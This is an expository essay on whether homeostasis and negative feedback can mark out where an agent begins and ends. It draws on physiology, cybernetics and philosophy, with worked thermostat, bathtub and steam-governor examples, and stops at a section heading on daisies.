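# Homeostasis as a way of telling where an agent begins and ends

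## What are homeostasis and negative feedback, and what does it mean to individuate an agent?

Homeostasis is the process of keeping a quantity within a range despite influences that would push it out. Physiologists use the word for how living things regulate their temperature, blood sugar and salts. An agent is, roughly, a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of some end. To individuate an agent is to say which part of the world it is, and so what counts as one agent rather than two or none. Some philosophers and theoretical biologists use homeostasis to do this. They hold that an agent keeps certain of its own conditions steady, and that we can find where it ends and its surroundings begin by tracing the causes that keep those conditions steady.

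A heated room with an old-fashioned thermostat shows the appeal of this proposal and most of its problems. The thermostat contains a strip of two metals that expand by different amounts as they warm, so the strip bends one way in warm air and the other way in cool air. A lever determines how far the strip must bend before it touches an electrical contact, and the occupant has set it to 20 °C. On a winter evening, the room loses heat through the walls and window. As the air cools, the strip bends until it touches the contact, and the current switches on a heater. As the air warms, the strip bends back, the heater goes off, and the room starts to cool again. With a simple device like this, the temperature swings by a degree or two around 20 °C.

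Which part of this, if any, is the agent? The strip is the only component that switches anything in response to temperature. But it doesn't heat the room, so perhaps the agent is the strip and the heater together. Those two can regulate the temperature only if air carries heat between them and walls keep the air in, which is a reason to count the whole room as the agent. The room in turn depends on the house for fuel and on a person who lives there to set the target of 20 degrees. Many people would say that this person is the only agent in the building.

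### Three questions

Some of that disagreement is only apparent, because people are answering different questions: whether there is an agent at all, where its boundary is, and whether it remains the same agent over time. Answering one doesn't fully answer the others. People who agreed that something in the room is an agent would still have to decide whether the heater is part of it. People who agreed that the strip and heater form one thing with a clear boundary could still disagree about whether it pursues a goal. And if a repairman replaced the strip this year and the heater the next, agreeing on those points wouldn't settle whether it is still the same system.

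Researchers who study artificial agents usually draw the agent's boundary themselves, so they don't have to ask where it lies. *When is an action caused from within?* (2019), a study of simulated creatures that run on small networks of nodes, uses "agent" for a set of nodes chosen beforehand, but acknowledges that a more basic account would need a way to find which subset of a larger network is the agent. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) reports that the AI theorists Orseau and Ring left open in their own work what an agent is and which part of the system it is.

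Many definitions deliberately answer together the questions of what makes something an agent and where it begins and ends. *Defining Agency*, by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, makes individuality a condition of agency, so only something that is already a distinct thing can qualify. This position is reasonable but open to dispute, and someone could accept the paper's account of the boundary while rejecting its account of agency.

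Sameness over time is easier to overlook because it usually raises no difficulty for most animals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Individuals* describes biological individuals as having boundaries in space and lasting for some period, but an account of the boundary need not explain what makes something the same individual over time. For example, a caterpillar's clear outline doesn't explain what makes the later moth the same animal. Horseman (2026), in *Biological Theories in the Domain of Physiology*, counts metamorphosis among the changes that homeostasis alone does not account for.

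### The loop and its parts

The basic vocabulary comes from engineering. The *regulated variable* is the quantity that the system keeps within its range. In the room, this is the temperature of the air next to the strip. The air by the window may be much colder, but the thermostat doesn't respond to it. In *A physiologist's view of homeostasis*, Modell, Cliff and colleagues (2015) reserve the term for quantities that the system has a sensor for. They contrast these with quantities that the system changes to keep the regulated variable in range, such as heart rate. The nervous system speeds up or slows down the heart to hold blood pressure steady, and no sensor measures heart rate directly. The heater's output has the same role in the room, where it switches between zero and full to keep the temperature nearly constant.

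A *disturbance* is anything else that changes the regulated variable, such as an open window, a frost or six guests. The *set point* is the value towards which the system corrects, here the 20 degrees on the lever. In *negative feedback*, a rise in a quantity has effects that lower it, and a fall has effects that raise it. (In positive feedback, a rise causes a further rise, as when a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker.) The *feedback loop* is the closed chain of causes through which the feedback works, here running from air to strip to contact to heater and back to air.

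Much of that chain lies outside the box on the wall. *Glycemia Regulation*, a paper about blood sugar, describes a loop in general as a controller and a controlled system, each of which receives the other's output, so what reaches the controlled system depends partly on its own past activity. This description distinguishes two roles inside the loop but includes no physical boundary such as a case, a wall or a skin. It doesn't establish where the loop's owner ends, or whether the loop has an owner.

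The roles in a homeostatic mechanism do not correspond one-to-one with physical parts. Modell and colleagues say such a mechanism needs five components: a sensor, something that establishes the normal range, an error detector that compares the two, a controller that works out a response, and effectors that carry it out. For human body temperature, they place sensors in the skin and the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain. They also place the control centre in the hypothalamus. The effectors are blood vessels, sweat glands and muscles. In the thermostat, one piece of bent metal senses, compares and controls.

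Negative feedback does not always produce homeostasis. Modell and colleagues point out that the reflex by which a stretched muscle contracts involves negative feedback but does not keep the body's internal environment constant. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, argues that standard feedback mechanisms do not hold a variable constant either, and that describing regulation this way is a mistake common to biology, engineering and the theory of causation. The room example supports his argument. If the air never cooled, the strip would never bend, because the loop works by responding to the small departures that it corrects.

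### From the blood to the thermostat

The idea is older than the engineering vocabulary. The French physiologist Claude Bernard wrote in 1878 that the fixity of the internal environment is the condition of free and independent life. Billman stresses in *Homeostasis* (2020) that Bernard meant the stability comes first and makes the free life possible. By "internal environment" Bernard meant the fluids around the tissues, chiefly blood plasma and lymph, and not the tissues themselves. So for Bernard, an animal carries some of its surroundings inside it, and there is a boundary between living part and environment within the body as well as at the skin. He thought that only birds and mammals kept their internal environment stable, and that the activity of a frog or a plant rose and fell with the weather.

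The American physiologist Walter Cannon coined "homeostasis" in 1926 and defined it at length in 1929. He chose *homeo-*, from the Greek for "similar", because the state the body maintains is only similar from one time to the next. He gave his figures as ranges, such as 70 to 130 milligrams per decilitre for normal blood glucose. Above this range, some of the glucose soaks into connective tissue, and the liver and muscles convert some into glycogen for storage. Below it, the stores release glucose again. Serious symptoms appear only when glucose falls to around 45, and it spills into the kidneys only above 180.

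Then came the cyberneticists, who studied control in animals and machines together. In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow proposed that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, with devices that correct their own course towards a target as the model. Physiologists took up the scheme and its mathematics. In 1965 Harold Hammel wrote the control of body temperature as

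R − R₀ = α(T_h − T_set)

where R is the body's rate of heat production, R₀ the resting rate, T_h the measured temperature, T_set the set point, and α a constant that fixes the strength of the response. (For heat production α has to be negative, so that a colder brain brings on more heat.) This is a thermostat, though one that turns the heater up and down by degrees. Textbooks soon defined homeostasis this way. The definition no longer mentioned blood, tissues or life, which is what allowed writers such as Ashby, Bateson and Powers to build general accounts of mind and behaviour on feedback, and it is also why the heated room seems to qualify.

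Physiologists have criticized the thermostat model for decades. Some objected that set points move. A person with a fever shivers and piles on blankets at a temperature that would make a healthy person sweat, so the body is defending a higher value. Others looked for the set point in the brain and could not find it. The physiologist Andrej Romanovsky prefers the term "balance point", meaning the value that results from many independent feedback loops.

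Others objected that regulation is predictive. In 1988, Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer introduced the word *allostasis*, meaning "stability through change", for the way an organism predicts what it will need and shifts its targets in advance. Blood pressure rises with activity, and metabolism and immune responses shift along with it. Similarly, a thermostat with a clock lowers its target to 16 degrees at night and raises it again an hour before anyone gets up. Allostasis matters for individuation because a system can persist while its targets change. If we identified the system in the room as "whatever holds this air at 20 degrees", we would have to conclude that it stops existing at eleven every night, when the target drops.

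Bechtel and Bich (2024), in *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon*, argue that these critics are attacking the cyberneticists' version of homeostasis, not Bernard and Cannon's. Bernard and Cannon thought the goal of regulation was to maintain conditions in which the tissues can work, and they did not insist on a particular means. Targets that change and anticipation then count as further ways of reaching that goal. The best evidence for this reading is Cannon's account of glucose soaking into connective tissue and seeping back out, a process in which nothing compares the glucose level with a set point. There is weaker evidence that the original framework could accommodate all later findings. Bernard treated hibernation as a failure of regulation, whereas later work found that hibernating mammals actively maintain a lower body temperature, and Bechtel and Bich accept that the framework needs extending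 beyond warm-blooded animals.

The argument is persuasive as history, but it creates a difficulty for individuating agents, because a sponge also soaks and seeps. In an animal, these processes are homeostatic because they serve the animal. Bechtel and Bich (2024) argue in *Situating homeostasis in organisms* that the organism is both what the mechanisms maintain and what deploys them. By this standard, a fever of one or two degrees is regulation, since it helps against an infection, and a rise of four or five is not. But then one needs to know what the organism is before one can say which processes are homeostatic, so one cannot use homeostasis to identify the organism without some independent account of organisms. The narrow, cybernetic notion avoids this circle because it requires only a loop and a target, but it therefore also applies to thermostats.

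Bich and Menatti, in *Homeostasis and Health* (2025), note that in the standard thermostat example a user sets the reference value. If having a goal of its own is part of being an agent, the fact that the occupant chooses the target temperature counts against considering the strip and the heater an agent.

The wider notion of homeostasis also allows regulation to extend beyond the body. Woods and Ramsay (2007), in *Homeostasis*, credit the psychobiologist Curt Richter with bringing behaviour into the concept. Mammals typically respond to a change in the surrounding temperature first through behaviour, such as curling up or going into a burrow. The burrow then helps keep the animal's body temperature stable. Whether this makes the burrow part of the animal is the same puzzle as whether the walls are part of whatever regulates the room's temperature.

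### What a criterion of individuation has to do

When biologists count living things, they know that counting some units and not others yields good explanations and predictions, but they lack a unified account of which units to count, as the philosopher Ellen Clarke observes in *The Multiple Realizability of Biological Individuals* (2013). Puppies are easy to count, but the Portuguese man-of-war is harder because it looks like one jellyfish and is a colony of many connected parts. In *The Problem of Biological Individuality*, Clarke sees an urgent need to arbitrate among the many existing proposals.

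A criterion for agents should at least include clear cases, such as dogs and people. It should also exclude clear non-cases, such as sand dunes, which turns out to be harder. For worlds that consist of a grid of cells changing by fixed rules, Orseau and Ring once suggested that one might choose a "heart" pattern, treat whatever protects it from destruction as the agent, and judge the agent by how long the heart survives. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* objects that this is trivial to achieve in a world whose rules never change any cell, because the heart survives forever there without anything protecting it. Thermostats are a poor test of a criterion because people disagree about whether they are agents. If a theory classifies dogs and sand dunes correctly, we have some reason to trust its classification of thermostats.

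The remaining requirement is that the criterion should not count one thing as many overlapping individuals. Some overlap is harmless. A liver cell is inside a dog, and both may count as individuals because they are different things that do different work. The problem arises if the criterion counts the dog, the dog without its tail, and the dog plus the air trapped in its coat each as the thing keeping this one body warm. Similarly, a theorist may say that the heated room contains no agent, or that the strip and the heater together are one. It would be much stranger to find three agents there at once: the pair, the pair plus the air, and the pair plus the air and the walls, all holding the same temperature with the same strip.

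## Why would anyone use homeostasis to mark out agents?

To identify agents, we need a way to tell when something is pursuing a goal. We can ask other people what they want, and we can usually guess what a dog wants. Guessing doesn't help with a bacterium or a termite colony, because part of what we are trying to find out is whether it wants anything. Negative feedback is attractive here because an observer can find a feedback loop and its parts just by studying what causes what.

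### Purpose without causes from the future

The physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow first tied purpose to feedback in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). They wanted to make purpose scientifically respectable again. Teleology, the explanation of things by the ends they serve, had a bad reputation because it seemed to need causes that come after their effects. If a cat runs in order to catch a mouse, the catch would have to explain running that happened before it. The paper explained purpose without backward causes. The gap between the cat's present state and the final one steers it at each moment, and that gap exists while the cat is running. The idea grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's attempt to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*.

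Their paper sorts behaviour into successively narrower classes. Behaviour is any change in a thing relative to its surroundings. It is active if the thing itself supplies the energy, so a cat's leap is active and the flight of a thrown stone is passive. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed towards a final condition in which the thing has a definite relation to another object or event. Purposeful behaviour involves feedback if signals from the goal correct it along the way. Behaviour with feedback can also be predictive, as when a cat runs towards where the mouse is about to be, whereas an amoeba only follows whatever attracts it.

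This scheme excludes many machines. People build clocks for a purpose, but a clock's movement doesn't head toward any final condition. A target-seeking torpedo qualifies because signals from the target ship keep correcting its course.

Rosenblueth and colleagues hold that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, yet they also list purposeful behaviour without it, such as a frog's strike at a fly, which is too fast for the eye to correct. They seem to reconcile the two by requiring only that signals from the goal direct the behaviour at some time, as when the frog sees the fly before striking, but a single look beforehand is not a feedback loop. The claim is much firmer for the narrower class they call teleological, which they define as behaviour controlled by negative feedback.

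Their best evidence for the analogy between animals and machines came from medicine. A patient with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, may look normal at rest. When he lifts a glass of water to drink, his hand swings more and more widely as it nears his mouth, and the water spills. A machine that follows a moving light fails in the same way if nothing damps its feedback, because each correction overshoots and causes a larger one. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

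None of this yet establishes where an agent ends. The paper starts from an object "relatively abstracted from its surroundings for study", so someone has already chosen the object, and the torpedo's casing and the cat's skin make that choice look obvious. But on this account, the torpedo is purposeful because of a loop that passes through the water to the ship and back. If the loop is what matters, it is odd to draw the agent's boundary at the casing.

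### Survival as staying within limits

A torpedo doesn't benefit from reaching its target, because doing so destroys it. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby looked for goals that a system has on its own account, and found them in survival. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), he observed that some of an animal's variables matter far more than others. Cutting a man's hair from four inches to one is trivial, but if his blood pressure drops from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30, he will soon die. The important variables, which Ashby called *essential variables*, also affect one another. If a rat's pulse falls to zero, its breathing soon stops, its body cools to room temperature and bacteria multiply in its tissues. An animal survives as long as its essential variables all stay within certain limits, and its behaviour is adaptive if it keeps them there.

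Ashby thought one could discover the essential variables without knowing any physiology. An observer would start members of a species in many different states and watch what happens. A large change in some variables soon disappears, but a large change in the essential ones leads to deviations that keep growing until the animal becomes something very different from what it was.

Ashby's procedure is useful for picking out individual agents, although he didn't present it that way. A dog has separate loops for glucose, temperature and water, and no single loop shows that all three belong to the same thing. The essential variables give us a reason to group them, because when one fails, it makes the others fail too.

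Homeostatic loops don't show where an organism ends. Ashby pointed out that sweating cools the body only if the surrounding air isn't already saturated with moisture, so even that loop runs partly outside the skin. A thirsty fish only has to swallow, while a thirsty antelope has to find a river and a way down to it, and he saw no point between the two where one kind of regulation becomes another. He therefore used "the system" to mean the organism and its environment together. The anatomical line between them is obvious, but he held that the functional line is partly arbitrary. If a mechanic with an artificial arm is repairing an engine, we can count the arm as part of the man or as part of the machinery he is struggling with. Ashby said the same of a sculptor's chisel, and even of the bones in the sculptor's arm, which his nervous system has to control much as it controls the chisel.

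### A machine that rewires itself

An animal also has to acquire feedback loops it wasn't born with. A kitten may walk straight into the first fire it meets, but a grown cat sits where its skin stays comfortably warm and moves if the fire flares up. Ashby wanted a mechanism that could make this kind of change without anyone designing the result, and he built one, the *homeostat*.

The machine has four units, each with a magnet on a pivot. It works like this:

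1. Each unit sends out an electric current in proportion to how far its magnet has swung from the centre.
2. The current goes to the other three units, where it pushes their magnets. Their movements change the currents they send back, so every magnet affects itself by way of the others.
3. On its way into a unit, each current passes through components that fix its direction and strength. With some settings the magnets return to the centre after a push. With others they run away from it faster and faster.
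4. If a magnet swings about 45 degrees, a stepping switch moves on and puts in new settings, which Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers.
5. If the magnets still run away, the switch steps again. Once they come back to the centre, it stops, and the settings stay as they are.

Four switches with 25 positions each give 390,625 combinations. A quick loop corrects the magnets, and a slower process replaces that loop when it fails. Ashby called a system of this kind *ultrastable*. The heated room has no such slower process, so if an electrician wired the thermostat backwards, it would turn the heater on when the air was warm and leave it on.

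In one trial Ashby reversed a connection between two units by hand. The magnets swung away from the centre, the switch stepped once, and they settled. When he reversed the connection again, they settled after three steps. In another trial he joined two magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together, which made the system unstable until the switches stepped to settings that made it stable. When he removed the fibre, the system became unstable again. The fibre had become part of what kept the magnets in the centre. This is a problem for the view that an agent's boundary should follow the manufacturer's parts list.

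As a living example, Ashby used an experiment in which a rat stood on an electrified grille and could stop the shocks by pressing a pedal. At first it jumped, squealed and bit the grille, and eventually it hit the pedal. After the tenth trial it usually went straight to the pedal. Ashby argued that the shocks drove changes in the rat's nervous system until one of them led to behaviour that ended the shocks. The rat's behaviour does resemble this process, but that shows only that random rewiring could produce such learning. Di Paolo (2006) describes a later light-seeking robot, built on similar principles, that adapted to having the left and right of its vision swapped. The robot's essential variables were the activity levels of its individual artificial neurons.

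### A test for what a system controls

Animals do many things at once, and much around them stays steady for reasons that have nothing to do with them. *Perceptual Control Theory* (Powers, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) describes a procedure, devised by the American control theorist William Powers, for finding out which quantities an animal is controlling. The experimenter guesses which quantity the animal controls, then disturbs it in a way that would change it if nothing were controlling it. The experimenter then checks whether the change appears or the animal's actions cancel it. Unlike in most experiments, the interesting result is that the measured variable barely changes.

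The heated room shows how the numbers work. Suppose we replace the on-off heater with one that gives more heat the colder the air is. In a simplified form of Powers's equation, the temperature beside the thermostat settles at

p = (G × r + d) / (1 + G)

where p is the temperature the thermostat senses, r is the set point, and d is what the temperature would be with the heater off. G is the *loop gain*, the strength of the correction. If G is 19, then for every degree that the air falls short of the set point, the heater adds enough heat to warm it by 19 degrees.

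If the set point is 20 °C and the room would sit at 8 °C without heating, the sensed temperature is (19 × 20 + 8) / 20, or 19.4 °C. Opening a window that would cool the unheated room to 2 °C, a fall of 6 degrees, lowers the sensed temperature by only 0.3 degrees, to 19.1 °C. The loop has cancelled 95 per cent of the disturbance, which supports the guess that the system controls temperature. If we had guessed humidity and let in some damp air, the humidity would have changed by the full amount expected without control.

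The test can also correct a guess that is nearly right, such as that the system controls the temperature of the whole room. Suppose a small lamp under the thermostat warms the air there by 4 degrees and barely affects the rest of the room. At the thermostat, d rises to 12 and p settles at 19.6 °C, hardly different from before. But the rest of the room is 4 degrees cooler, at 15.6 °C, so the system controls only the temperature of the air by the strip.

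Field researchers have run a similar test on beavers. A beaver building a dam may be trying to quiet the sound of running water. When experimenters played that sound through a loudspeaker, the beavers piled mud on the loudspeaker. Powers and colleagues also cite experiments in which rats had to press a lever for all their food. The rats kept eating 20 to 25 grams a day whether a gram took 20 presses or 1,000, as one would expect if they were varying their pressing to control their food intake.

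The theory puts the parts of the loop that sense, compare and produce an output inside the controlling system. It puts the controlled quantity outside, along with the physical link through which the output affects it. In Marken's example in *The Study of Living Control Systems*, Romeo controls his distance from Juliet, and nobody would say that the distance is part of Romeo. Powers's test therefore finds the controlled quantity first. To find the system's parts, an experimenter could then disable them one at a time, for example by covering the strip or unplugging the heater, and see when the system stops resisting disturbances.

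### Drawing the line around the circuit

The anthropologist Gregory Bateson used the feedback loop itself to decide where to draw the boundary. In *Form, Substance, and Difference* (1970), he described a blind man tapping his way down a street with a stick, and called it nonsense to ask whether the man's mind stops at his skin, at the handle or halfway down the stick. The stick is a path for information, like the nerves in the man's arm, and Bateson proposed drawing the boundary so that it doesn't cut any such path in a way that leaves things inexplicable. To explain how the man walks, we need the whole loop from the street to the stick to the man and back to the street. When he sits down to lunch, the boundary no longer includes the stick, because it plays no part in how he eats.

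Unlike the 1943 account of purpose, this gives us a rule for drawing boundaries, and a reason to count the stick. If we stop at the man's hand, nothing we have included explains why he changes direction. In the heated room, we need the air to explain why the strip bends, and the strip to explain why the heater switches on and off. The rule gives less guidance about the walls, which keep the warm air in but don't carry any signal round the circuit.

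Bateson followed information rather than matter or energy because, in living things and control systems, differences have effects out of proportion to the energy they carry. A tax form that someone fails to send carries no energy, but it can still prompt the tax office to act. He agreed that the skin is a sensible boundary for an energy budget, because we can measure what crosses it. But for explaining behaviour, he wrote, the boundaries "must enclose, not cut, the relevant pathways". So he accepted that where a mind ends depends on what we are trying to explain.

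Bateson also drew a much larger conclusion. He argued that an organism that destroys its environment destroys itself, so the unit that survives must be the organism in its environment, and he spoke of a mind present in the whole ecosystem. This argument is weaker than the one about the stick. A tenant who burns down the house has nowhere to live, but that doesn't make the tenant and the house one thing. Bateson's own rule would include the house only if there were some circuit that we couldn't explain without the house.

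### Mounds and tumours

The biologist J. Scott Turner reached a similar view of the skin through physiology. Termites build, repair and rebuild a mound that affects how air moves between their nest and the outside, which does roughly for the colony what lungs do for a mammal. In *The Extended Organism*, Turner proposed that structures built by animals can be organs of physiology, in principle no different from those inside the body. On his view, the homeostatic loop can include the mound's soil as well as the termites.

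A letter in the science review Inference objects that the termites are alive and the mound is not, and that homeostasis alone isn't enough to define life. The second objection is serious for anyone who wants to rely on homeostasis alone. The first doesn't settle whether the mound is part of the organism, since we count a dog's hair as part of the dog even though the visible part isn't alive.

In *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (2019), the developmental biologist Michael Levin uses goals to define where a self begins and ends. For him, a self consists of the parts that work together towards particular goal states, where a goal is what a feedback system acts to bring about. Its outer limit is the most distant events, in space and time, that it can measure and tries to affect. A tick responds to what is right next to it and remembers little. A dog remembers a good deal, but nobody can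 get it to care about what will happen two weeks from now or several miles away. People sometimes worry about the death of the sun. Levin takes homeostasis to be the "atom" from which selves with wider goals grew, beginning with cells that kept a few internal conditions steady.

We use a self's goals to decide which parts to group together, but the events it cares about are not parts of it. The sun, for example, isn't part of a person who worries about it. When experimenters displace a tadpole's eyes and jaws, the organs move along unusual paths and stop when they have formed a largely normal frog's face. No single cell is the size of a face, so Levin assigns this goal to the group of cells that reaches it. He also allows selves to overlap, so a cell, an organ and an animal may each have goals in the same body.

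Levin also applies the idea to cancer. Healthy cells share electrical signals through channels called gap junctions. In his account, when those channels close, a cell stops working for the body and starts working for itself, and the boundary of its self shrinks to its own surface. A later paper, *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, uses the same channels to explain how a self grows when cells join up.

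If this view is right, changing the electrical state of cells should be able to start or stop cancer, and experiments support this. In tadpoles with normal genes, changing the voltage of one group of cells made ordinary pigment cells behave like spreading melanoma. The opposite kind of voltage change kept human cancer genes from producing tumours. These results are good evidence that electrical signals help keep cells behaving normally, but weaker evidence that a self has shrunk, because we would expect the same results if the cells had merely lost a signal that held back their growth.

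### What the loop offers

These writers would trace much the same loop in the heated room but draw the agent's boundary in different places. Powers's scheme includes the thermostat and heater but not the air. Bateson would include the air if he wanted to explain the temperature. Ashby would treat the line between the equipment and the air as partly a matter of convenience. Turner would probably look beyond the equipment to the occupant, whose body the heating serves. Levin's measure would give a very small self, limited to the present temperature of the air beside the thermostat's strip.

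Homeostasis doesn't require a mind, so we can ask whether an embryo or a colony is an agent without first deciding whether it thinks or feels. It also isn't tied to any size or material. According to *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, the cyberneticists had concluded that the problem, in both organisms and machines, was one of signals in closed paths. Such a path can run through a cell membrane or across a savannah. A criterion based on skin wouldn't apply to a termite colony, and one based on nerves would exclude every plant.

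The main attraction of homeostasis is that people who disagree about a particular boundary can test it. For example, one person might say that a blind man's stick is part of the feedback loop that keeps him on the pavement, and another might say that his hat is. Without the stick, he no longer corrects his course when he drifts towards the kerb, or does so much less well, but he still corrects it without the hat. Few theories of agency allow such a simple test, although feedback is so common that many things besides agents may pass it.

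## How little does it take to have negative feedback?

A bathtub has negative feedback whenever the tap is running and the plug is out. As the water gets deeper, its pressure drives it through the drain faster, and the level stops rising once water leaves as fast as it arrives. If someone adds or removes a bucketful of water, the level gradually returns to where it was. Weinberger takes this example from a 1994 paper on causality by Iwasaki and Simon.

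If D is the depth, Q_in the flow from the tap and Q_out the flow down the drain, then in suitable units

dD/dt = Q_in − Q_out

The outflow, Q_out, depends on the depth, D, and on the size of the drain, K. In the simplest version Q_out = K × D, and the depth settles at Q_in / K, where Q_in is the inflow from the tap. The flow through a real drain rises less steeply with depth, but that doesn't affect the argument. If the tap delivers 10 litres a minute and the drain lets out half a litre a minute for each centimetre of depth, the water settles at 20 centimetres.

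The tub meets the definition of negative feedback, and so does almost anything else that settles into a stable state. Weinberger cites a proof by Dash that, in models of this kind, a changing quantity can reach a stable equilibrium only if it influences its own rate of change, directly or through other quantities. A cup of tea loses heat more slowly as it cools towards the temperature of the kitchen, so it has a feedback loop too.

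### The governor of a steam engine

A defender of the criterion might say we should look instead at devices that engineers built to regulate something. Weinberger's main example is the Watt governor, which controlled the speed of steam engines. The engine turns an upright spindle that carries two heavy balls on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards, and a linkage from the arms partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens.

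One equation gives the engine's speed, ω:

I dω/dt = P₁ − P

Here P₁ is the turning force of the steam, P is the opposing force of the workload, and I measures how hard it is to change the speed of the rotating parts. Another equation gives the angle of the arms, θ:

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

The first term on the right is the outward push from the rotation (n is a constant), the second is gravity pulling an arm of length l back down, and the third is friction. This is the equation for a pendulum rotating around a spindle, and it contains a feedback loop even with no steam valve attached. If someone lifts the arms too high, gravity brings them back. Weinberger concludes that negative feedback doesn't distinguish the governor from simpler systems that settle into equilibrium.

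He thinks the governor's real achievement is to match the supply of steam to the work. Suppose a mill owner connects another loom. The engine slows a little, the arms drop, more steam comes in, and the engine settles at a slightly lower speed. It can't return to the old speed, because the arms would hang at the old angle and let in the old amount of steam, which is too little to drive the extra loom. The change in speed is small, since speed varies inversely with the square root of a quantity that grows with the load.

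Matching is a better description of what the governor does, but it doesn't distinguish the governor from the tub either. Weinberger points out that the tub's outflow comes to match its inflow in the same way.

### The heated room without its thermostat

We can make the same comparison in the heated room by taking the thermostat away. Suppose again that the heater gives more heat the colder the air is. If T is the temperature inside, O the temperature outside and S the set point, then

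dT/dt = −a(T − O) + k(S − T)

The first term is the heat that leaks through the walls, and the second is the heat from the heater. Let a be 0.1 per hour, k be 0.9 per hour and S be 20 °C. The temperature settles where the two terms cancel:

T = (aO + kS) / (a + k) = 18 + 0.1 × O

The room settles at 18 °C when it is 0 °C outside and at 19 °C when it is 10 °C outside. The thermostat doesn't hold the temperature constant, and on a cold day the room never reaches the set point.

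If we disconnect the thermostat, k becomes zero. We leave the heater running steadily at a level that would warm the air by 1.8 degrees an hour if no heat escaped. The room still settles at 18 °C when it is 0 °C outside, but it settles at 28 °C when it is 10 °C outside. The thermostat reduces this 10-degree shift in the room's temperature to 1 degree.

That is a large practical difference, but the room without a thermostat also corrects disturbances. If a gust cools the air by 2 degrees, the room with the thermostat is about 0.7 degrees below its settled temperature an hour later. The other room takes ten hours to recover as much. In both rooms, the air returns to its settled temperature at a rate proportional to its distance from that temperature. The constant is 1 per hour with the thermostat and 0.1 without.

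We could get the fast recovery back without a thermostat. Suppose we also remove the heater and put the room next to a large hall that stays at 20 °C, with a thin partition between them. Heat now comes through the partition in proportion to the difference between the hall and the room, which is k(S − T) again, with S now the hall's temperature. If the partition is thin enough for k to be 0.9, the room's temperature behaves just as it did with the thermostat. We couldn't tell from a record of that temperature, however long, which arrangement produced it, so we would have to look at the equipment.

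Mathematical definitions of homeostasis don't separate these cases either. Cardoso de Andrade, Madeira and Antoneli (2022), in *Homeostatic Mechanisms in Biological Systems*, distinguish *perfect homeostasis*, in which an output doesn't change at all over a range of inputs, from *near-perfect homeostasis*, in which it stays within a fixed margin, δ. As the outside temperature goes from 0 to 20 °C, the room with the thermostat stays within 1 degree of 19 °C, so it has near-perfect homeostasis if δ is 1. The room with steady heating stays within 10 degrees of 28 °C, so it also has near-perfect homeostasis if δ is 10. Biologists can often justify a margin by what an animal's tissues can stand, but the definition doesn't include one.

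A stricter criterion might count only systems that do reach their set point. Engineers achieve this with *integral control*, which Weinberger says became available only in the 1920s and which now keeps cars at a steady speed. For the room, it adds a term to the heating:

heating = k(S − T) + m ∫(S − T) dt

The integral is a running total of past shortfalls, and m is a constant that sets how strongly the total affects the heating. While the room is too cold, the total and the heating both keep growing, until the air is at exactly 20 °C. Weinberger argues that such a controller has a set point in a sense that the governor doesn't, because something inside it has to record how far it has been from the target.

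This is a real difference in causal structure, but by this test a bathtub regulates its outflow more strictly than Watt's governor regulated an engine. The bathtub's depth is a running total of inflow minus outflow, and its outflow is proportional to that total. If someone doubles the size of the drain, the outflow jumps to 20 litres a minute, then returns to exactly 10 as the level falls from 20 centimetres to 10.

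### The ball in the bowl

Philosophers have usually discussed the problem with simpler objects. If we push a ball up the side of a round bowl, it rolls back. For small pushes the force towards the centre is roughly

F = −mgx / R

where m is the ball's mass, g the strength of gravity, x the distance from the centre and R the radius of the bowl. The further the ball strays, the harder gravity pulls it back, and friction eventually stops it at the bottom. A pendulum comes to rest in the same way.

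Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls this the *equilibrium problem*. The traditional signs of a goal are that a system can reach the same state from many starting points (*plasticity*) and corrects for disturbances (*persistence*). A woodpecker hunting for grubs shows both, but so does the ball. The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel, who defended this approach to goals, conceded that the two signs apply to "well nigh all processes in which some equilibrium state is restored".

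If we accepted the result and said that balls and pendulums have goals, Nagel thought the concept of a goal would become useless, since it would no longer separate anything from anything else. Bedau adds that accepting the result gives the wrong answer for broken regulators. If someone bends the strip in a thermostat so that the room stays at 26 °C, the system would count as successfully pursuing 26 °C, and we couldn't say that it was failing at anything.

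Bedau rejects the idea that an equilibrium becomes a goal when people take an interest in it, because there are surely living things that nobody has discovered, and they have goals too. Someone may also care very much whether a ball returns to the bottom of a bowl, but that doesn't give the ball a goal.

The first critics of cybernetics paid little attention to feedback itself. Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, observes that the philosophers Richard Taylor and Israel Scheffler mainly attacked Rosenblueth and colleagues for assuming that one can study behaviour without looking inside the thing that behaves, and for choosing the word "teleological". According to Wimsatt, both sides accepted the concept of feedback more or less on intuition.

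Taylor noticed that the cyberneticists' definitions were too broad. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he pointed out that if behaviour is any change in a thing relative to its surroundings, then a perfectly static object behaves whenever other things move around it. This problem is limited, because Rosenblueth and colleagues went on to narrow the class, which excludes a rock in a stream because it doesn't supply the energy for any of its "behaviour". The problem with feedback is harder to avoid, because feedback was supposed to do the narrowing. As Taylor restated it, negative feedback controls an object when the effects of its behaviour act back on it indirectly and oppose whatever it is doing, and water rising in a tub meets that definition.

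Wimsatt wrote in *Function, Organization, and Selection* that almost every property that seems distinctive of life has a counterpart in very simple physical systems. For example, population cycles, competition and extinctions could occur in a mixture of molecules that each help make more of their own kind from the same raw material. He looked for the difference between life and these systems in adaptive organization, which only natural selection can explain.

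### A planet of daisies

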